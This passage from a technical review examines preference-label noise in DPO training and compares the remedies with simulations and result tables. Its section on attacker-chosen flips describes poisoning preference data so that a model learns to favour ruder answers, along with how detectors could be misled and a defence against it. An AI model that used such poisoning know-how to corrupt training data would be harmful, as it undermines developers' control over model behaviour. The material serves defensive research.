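A trained model also has to estimate the margins. In simulations where flips occurred only on pairs with a margin of at least 3.5, RW-DPO flagged 95 percent of the flips and 0.8 percent of the correct labels. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on randomly flipped labels, RW-DPO flagged only 30 to 31 percent of the flips, along with 11 to 13 percent of the correct labels. With 10 percent of labels flipped, about three in four flagged labels were therefore correct. If the same detection rates held at a flip rate of 5 percent,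 nearly nine in ten would be correct. When most flagged labels are correct, discounting them is safer than reversing them.

### When a model confirms its own mistakes

All the methods for individual labels share a weakness because they rely on a model trained on those same labels to judge them. If the model is wrong about some kind of pair, its predictions contradict the correct labels for those pairs, and training then discounts the evidence that could have corrected it. This risk is greatest for hard examples, where the model may not yet have learned why the correct label is right.

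Training with the sigmoid loss can be slow to correct a confident mistake. In the earlier one-pair calculation, a correct label needs a training time of 415 to bring a margin of −6 back to zero under the sigmoid loss, compared with 7 under the log loss.

RE-PO can mistake sincere minority preferences for errors in the same way. Suppose an annotator who always prefers short answers judges only pairs that differ in length, and the model gives each of this annotator's labels a probability of 10 percent. Suppose also that RE-PO initially estimates the annotator's reliability at 90 percent. If the model stays the same, that estimate falls to 50 percent after one update, 10 percent after two and about 1 percent after three. RE-PO then treats each of the annotator's votes for a short answer as evidence for the long one.

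The likelihood alone cannot rule out such errors. Luo and colleagues point out that RW-DPO's likelihood stays the same if we reverse all the preferences and change every weight from w to 1 − w. Only the penalty and the initial DPO fit make training treat the majority of labels as correct, which is reasonable if most labels of each kind are correct.

Developers train normally at first to keep early mistakes from persisting. RW-DPO's flags became more precise after a second pass over the data, because the model's margins had become more informative. But if training continues until the model memorises the flipped labels, its predictions will match them and there will be nothing left to flag.

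Cho and colleagues tested whether PLC-DPO reinforces its own mistakes. With 20 percent of labels flipped at random, the average flip share was 47 percent for flipped labels and 20 percent for the others. When one flipped label was compared with one unflipped label, the flipped one had the higher share 73 percent of the time. Extending the initial period of ordinary training from 7 to 30 percent of all training hardly changed this figure. Only 1.9 percent of the total correction occurred in the first fifth of training, so early errors had little chance to spread.

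They also looked at 8,000 pairs without added flips. The flip share predicted fairly well where a separate reward model disagreed with the recorded label. This is some evidence that PLC-DPO was not just confirming its own errors, but the reward model may be wrong about the same hard examples. Having people relabel a random sample of flagged and unflagged pairs would be a more direct test. Luo and colleagues are less positive about how well the method targets flips. When they applied its formula to their own fine-tuned model, it applied about as much correction to correct labels as to flipped ones.

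Random flips are an easy test for the objection because they leave most labels of every kind correct. In other simulations, Luo and colleagues made flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference, so the initial fit pointed in the wrong direction. RW-DPO reduced the error in direction only from 0.591 to 0.566, compared with 0.153 for a model trained on corrected labels. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that PLC-DPO may also fail when the language model and its reference model make the same errors.

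Discarding correct labels can hurt training on cleaner data. Cho and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Nectar, a dataset with comparatively few errors. ROPO's answers won only 26 percent of comparisons with answers from ordinary DPO, but 69 percent when 30 percent of the labels were flipped. ROPO's filter may have removed many useful labels from the clean data, although the comparison does not separate the filter's effect from that of the rest of the method.

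### Flips chosen by an attacker

Random flips are spread evenly over a dataset, but an attacker can choose which labels to flip. Suppose only 200 of 10,000 comparisons show whether annotators prefer polite answers. Random flips at a rate of 1.5 percent would reverse about three of these labels. An attacker who reverses 150 of the 200 also changes only 1.5 percent of the dataset, but three quarters of the relevant labels now favour the ruder answer.

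Methods that look for contradicted labels would make the attack worse. The model learns to agree with the attacker's 150 wrong labels, so these methods would flag the 50 correct ones as mistakes.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) proposes a defence that does not try to identify the flipped labels. It analyses language models whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from a normalising constant. In these models, reversing a label changes its gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the model has learned so far. A developer can therefore calculate before training how much damage each flip could do.

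The defence removes the K pairs where a flipped label could do the most damage, where K is the largest number of flips the developer expects. A gentler version reduces their weight instead. Yang and colleagues prove that, if the parameters stay within a bounded region, any set of up to K flips can move the trained model only a limited distance from the one ordinary DPO would produce on clean labels.

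This defence can itself do harm, because the pairs whose answers differ most can also be the most informative. Removing them changes the result even if nobody has attacked the data. The developer also has to guess K. An attacker can avoid the filter by choosing pairs with smaller differences, but each flip then has less effect.

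## Do the remedies improve trained models?

When researchers flip 10 to 30 percent of labels at random, several remedies produce better language models than plain DPO. On data without added flips, the gains are smaller and less consistent, and label smoothing often makes the model worse. Some remedies beat DPO even when they use the flipped labels and DPO uses the original ones, which suggests that part of their advantage has little to do with labelling errors.

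### The damage without a remedy

Gao and colleagues report that 10 percentage points more noise in the preference labels can lower a model's win rate by 30 points. They had a language model with 770 million parameters write eight answers to each prompt and grouped the answers into four pairs. They treated the preferences of a reward model with 11 billion parameters as correct, added noise to them, and trained the language model on the noisy preferences with DPO. The same reward model then compared the language model's new answers with those from before the training. They repeated each experiment 5 to 10 times.

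Win rate drops steeply only when the labels are close to useless. Adding 10 points of noise lowers it by 20 to 30 points above 40 percent noise, but by less than 10 points below 30 percent. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons at 45 percent noise. The drop steepens because going from 10 to 20 percent flips reduces the lead of correct labels over wrong ones from 80 to 60 percent of the dataset, while going from 40 to 50 percent removes it. The 30-point figure is therefore a poor guide to the effect of flip rates of 11 percent or less, the range that agreement between human annotators suggests.

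Im and Li proved that a model can tolerate many flipped labels if preferred and rejected answers form well-separated clusters in its internal features. If the clusters overlap more, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the fraction of labels flipped, so raising that fraction from 10 to 40 percent requires about 16 times as much data.

Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B tested this with two sets of statements about how an AI might behave, averaging over ten runs. In one set, about wanting to remove safety precautions, the clusters were close together and accuracy began to fall at low flip rates. In the other, the clusters were more than three times as far apart and accuracy held up to higher flip rates. The pattern was similar for DPO, IPO and a third loss, and when the noise came from less decisive annotators rather than slips. The theory covers only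 a choice between two single-token answers, which is much simpler than comparing two essays.

More data also keeps helping under at least one kind of heavy noise. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger reward model. They used each trained model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers and scored the picks with the larger model. The highest score they could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 percent.

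They then drew the labels at random by the Bradley–Terry rule, which changed 33.6 percent of them. The formula still explained about 95 percent of the variation in the scores, down from about 99 percent. The curve therefore kept its shape, but this fit does not measure how much the noise reduced the reward, because a lower curve can have the same shape.

Bradley–Terry noise is easier to learn from than errors at a constant rate, because it produces fewer wrong labels when one response is clearly better. In this experiment, a pair with a true margin of 3 received the wrong label only about 5 percent of the time. If the researchers had instead flipped 33.6 percent of labels regardless of margin, that pair would have been mislabeled seven times as often, and no recorded preference could have implied a margin above 0.7.

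It is less clear whether the difference matters for the finished language model. Gao and colleagues compared both kinds of noise at equal rates and found no significant difference in win rates. This may be because win rates depend mainly on the ranking of the answers, which uniform flips tend to preserve.

### Remedies on flipped labels

Luo and colleagues compared their method, RW-DPO, with several others in simulations where they knew the true weights of a linear reward model. They flipped 10 to 40 percent of the labels at random and repeated each setting 100 times. The table gives both the total error in the fitted weights, relative to the size of the true weights, and the error in their direction.

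| Method | Total error | Error in direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.632 | 0.383 |
| Robust DPO | 0.406 | 0.383 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.394 | 0.377 |
| Exact noisy likelihood (Copas's model) | 0.385 | 0.374 |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.378 |
| Plain DPO with correct labels | 0.162 | 0.150 |

The remedies reduced the total error by more than a third but left the direction of the weights almost unchanged. In a linear model, the direction of the weights determines which answer ranks higher, and their size determines how large the margins are. So the remedies undid much of the compression without making the rankings much better. RW-DPO's lead over the likelihood from 1988 was consistent but tiny. Its advantage was clearer on data without flips, where its total error was 0.178, compared with 0.311 for the exact likelihood and 0.445 for robust DPO, though plain DPO's error was lower still at 0.162. The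 researchers tuned every method on clean validation data, which developers rarely have.

They also fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback. They used a public reward model to compare the fine-tuned model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on unflipped labels. The table gives the win rates in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs.

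| Method | No added flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0 ± 1.1 | 45.9 ± 1.0 | 41.7 ± 1.8 | 34.5 ± 0.2 |
| Label smoothing | not tested | 43.9 ± 0.9 | 36.6 ± 0.8 | 29.9 ± 0.6 |
| Robust DPO | not tested | 49.4 ± 0.6 | 46.6 ± 0.8 | 40.0 ± 1.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 ± 0.5 | 53.7 ± 0.6 | 54.2 ± 1.7 | 54.0 ± 1.8 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 ± 0.2 | 53.4 ± 1.2 | 53.7 ± 1.1 | 55.1 ± 2.9 |

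Label smoothing and robust DPO both used the true flip rate, an advantage they would not have in practice. Robust DPO recovered most of the loss with 10 percent of labels flipped but only about a third of it with 30 percent flipped. Label smoothing did worse than plain DPO every time, as expected from a method that compresses the margins further.

The added flips barely hurt RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, but finding the wrong labels can't fully explain this. PLC-DPO's corrections were much less targeted than RW-DPO's, yet the two methods had practically the same win rates. Both also beat plain DPO when there were no added flips. They may have corrected errors already present in UltraFeedback, but their accuracy on clean preferences fell slightly, which counts against that explanation. Both methods may instead limit DPO's margins, which could help in a test with a very weak KL penalty (β was 0.01).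 Comparing them with DPO at a higher β or with earlier stopping would help settle this. The fine-tuning test also left out the exact noisy likelihood, which had nearly matched RW-DPO in the simulations.

Cho and colleagues tested more of the methods that discount individual labels, again with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With 30 percent of labels flipped, their own PLC-DPO won 62 percent of comparisons with DPO trained on unflipped labels. ROPO won 57 percent, RE-PO 39 percent and Dr. DPO 34 percent. These figures come from one run on 80 prompts, so each has a margin of error of about 11 points. PLC-DPO's lead over Dr. DPO is probably real, but its lead over ROPO could easily be chance. Without added flips, label smoothing lost to plain DPO in 18 of 21 comparisons across three models and seven test sets.

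Protection against heavy noise can also reduce performance when labels are fairly good. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) reports that the less cautious settings of DPO-PRO did well at low noise but got worse faster than the more cautious ones as noise increased.

### A comparison with no new loss to promote

Researchers who propose a new loss usually also choose the test, the settings and the competing methods. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) proposed no new loss and compared plain DPO with 19 variants, including label smoothing and IPO. The variants shared code, data and training settings. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each loss on school-level maths problems. After correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better than plain DPO.

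Li added no label flips, and a program can check answers to maths problems, so the labels probably contained few errors. The study therefore provides little evidence about how the losses handle bad labels. It is more useful for judging how large a gain must be before we believe it. Plain DPO solved 49.8 percent of the problems on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. The best variant scored 4.1 points higher, but this gain did not reach the corrected threshold for significance.

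Model size changed the results even more. SimPO, a variant without a reference model, was the worst of the preference losses at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. Most of the noise experiments above used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, so their rankings may not hold for larger models. Li also found a software fault that made supposedly independent runs identical, so a very small reported spread does not always mean that a result is reliable.

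### Removing or flipping suspicious labels

Developers can also clean the data and then train normally. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 cleaning methods on four public datasets. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a reward model not used in the cleaning.

One method comes from a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues (a different team from the two Wang teams above). It trains several reward models on the dataset with different random seeds, averages their margins, and treats the pairs with the lowest average margin as mislabelled. Another method checks each label against the votes of six public reward models. The table shows average scores, where higher is better.

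| Treatment | Anthropic dialogue | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs with the lowest margins | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Flip pairs with the lowest margins | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Remove pairs that most models vote against | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip pairs that most models vote against | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
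| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing suspicious pairs gave a higher score than flipping their labels in 16 of the 20 cases where Yeh and Li tried both. They examined 50 HelpSteer2 pairs flagged by majority vote and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without product data. Flipping the label cannot repair such a pair, because neither answer is clearly right.

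Removing the pairs with the lowest margins helped on three of the four datasets, though the gain on HelpSteer2 was negligible. The researchers tried removing 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of pairs and reported the best result for each dataset, which biases the comparison in the method's favor. On UltraFeedback, removing any of these shares lowered the score. Keeping only complex prompts, a rule that ignores the labels, did about as well or better on all four datasets. Improvement after cleaning therefore does not prove that the removed labels were wrong.

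Removal by majority vote, which the same research group had proposed earlier, was the only method that raised the score on every dataset. It does more than clean up the original labels, because it also uses what six other reward models learned from other data. The reward model that scored the results may favor the same responses as those six. Robust DPO, trained on the uncleaned data, scored below plain DPO on all four datasets, though the flip rate may have been poorly chosen.

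Whether filtering helps depends on the kind of noise. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs whose answers received very different scores from their correct reward model. This improved training under Bradley–Terry noise, even when it removed more than half the data, because most of the errors were on close pairs. It did not help with uniform flips, which were as common among the remaining pairs as among the removed ones. Discarding close pairs therefore reduces random errors on hard comparisons but leaves careless clicks on obvious pairs in the data.

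### Errors that follow a pattern

Most tests flip labels uniformly, which is the easiest case for many remedies. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) also tests flips that depend on the lengths of the answers. It compares its own method, GAPO, with plain DPO and Dr. DPO, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model and Anthropic's dialogue data. The table shows how often each trained model ordered pairs correctly.

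| Method | No added flips | 10% uniform | 10% by length | 40% uniform | 40% by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 63.3% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 57.0% | 52.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 65.4% | 62.1% | 58.8% | 44.9% |
| GAPO | 66.8% | 65.6% | 63.3% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

With plain DPO, flipping 10 percent of labels uniformly lowered accuracy by one point, while flipping 10 percent according to length lowered it by almost twelve. The larger drop may be partly due to chance, since accuracy was slightly higher at 20 percent. Dr. DPO did well at 10 percent but worse than plain DPO from 20 percent onwards. At 40 percent it was less accurate than random guessing, so it had apparently learned part of the wrong rule. This is a natural risk for a method that gives more weight to labels the model already predicts well. Real annotators and AI judges have habits such as favouring longer answers, so results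 with uniform flips probably overstate how well these methods work.

### Accuracy, win rates and the choice of judge

A reward model can order more pairs correctly without producing a better language model, and the reverse is also possible. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. If developers use it to pick the best of several answers, doubling all the scores doesn't change which answer is picked. By that standard, label errors that shrink the margins between scores are harmless as long as the order stays the same. The size of the margins still matters in training with a KL penalty.

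The size of the measured improvement also depends on the judge. Cho and colleagues measured most win rates with a public reward model, then checked some of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For a 7-billion-parameter model on the same set of 80 prompts, PLC-DPO's win rate over plain DPO was 77 percent with the reward model as judge and 61 percent with Claude. ROPO's was 72 percent with the reward model and 55 percent with Claude. The methods ranked the same under both judges, but the gains were smaller under Claude. Luo and colleagues used the same public reward model for their fine-tuning results, without a second judge in the main comparison.

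Different measures of answer quality can give opposite results. On UltraFeedback, GPT-4o rated the answers from the model trained without the lowest-margin pairs as equal or better in 68 percent of cases, but the reward model gave them a lower average score. The 68 percent includes ties, so the cleaned data may not have led to better answers in most cases.

### Checking probabilities against repeated labels

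The main results in these comparisons are win rates, average scores and accuracies, which do not show whether a prediction of 99 percent is justified. To check that, developers need held-out pairs that several people have judged independently, under the same instructions as the training data.

The simplest check is to group pairs by predicted probability. If a model predicts 1,000 labels with about 99 percent probability each, about 10 of the recorded labels should differ from its predictions. If 50 differ, the model is overconfident about the labels. If a model was trained with a built-in error rate, developers first need to convert its predicted preferences into probabilities of recorded labels.

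Grouping can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model predicts 90 percent for every pair in a group, but the true rate is 99 percent for half of them and 81 percent for the other half. The group average looks perfect. With two independent labels per pair, developers can detect this. Let p be the predicted probability that the first answer wins, and let y₁ and y₂ be the two labels, recorded as 1 if the first answer won and 0 otherwise. If q is the true rate for that pair, then

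average of (p − y₁)(p − y₂) = (p − q)²

The two labels are independent, so their randomness cancels on average. With a single label, the average is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which combines the model's error with the annotators' randomness. If a model predicts 99 percent where the true rate is 90 percent, the product averages 0.0081, whose square root is 9 percentage points. With 10,000 such pairs, the estimated gap would usually fall between 8 and 10 points.

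The test pairs must include those on which annotators disagreed. If developers remove these pairs, as the creators of some public datasets do, overconfident predictions will look justified. The check also applies only to recorded labels. Estimating which response annotators meant to choose requires a separate estimate of the flip rate.

Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO's internal weights with repeated human judgements from the MultiPref dataset. The average weight for "tie" was 8.1 percent on pairs where annotators agreed unanimously, 9.0 percent where they diverged and 10.0 percent where most called a tie. The average rose as expected, but far too little for developers to use the weights to identify ties.

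### Grades and ties in practice

Many annotators record how much better an answer is, and developers have used these grades in several ways. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three:

- The developers of Llama 2 required a larger margin for stronger preferences. They subtracted up to 3 points from the model's margin before computing the log loss.
- The developers of HelpSteer2 multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 depending on the grade.
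- Others turned the grades into target probabilities, for instance 95, 85, 75 and 65 percent.

Only target probabilities give a single label a finite best margin, which is 2.9 for the strongest of these grades and 0.6 for the weakest. The developer still has to choose the probabilities. Under the other two approaches, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and an accidental click on the strongest grade does more harm than before. For example, multiplying the loss by 3 also triples the gradient from the wrong label.

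Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning the boundaries between grades from the data. Their model divides the margins into intervals, one for each grade, with a tie in the middle. If the boundaries of the tie interval are at −1 and 1, two answers with equal scores have a 46 percent chance of a tie, and answers 3 points apart have a 10 percent chance. Near-ties can then stay in the training data without anyone having to pick a winner arbitrarily. On held-out pairs, the predicted grade was within one step of the recorded grade about 85 percent of the time.

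However, grades alone do not prevent extreme scores. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model can place every training pair in its correct interval, the loss again has no finite optimum, because scaling up the scores and boundaries together keeps lowering the loss. They therefore add a penalty, as developers do for ordinary comparisons.
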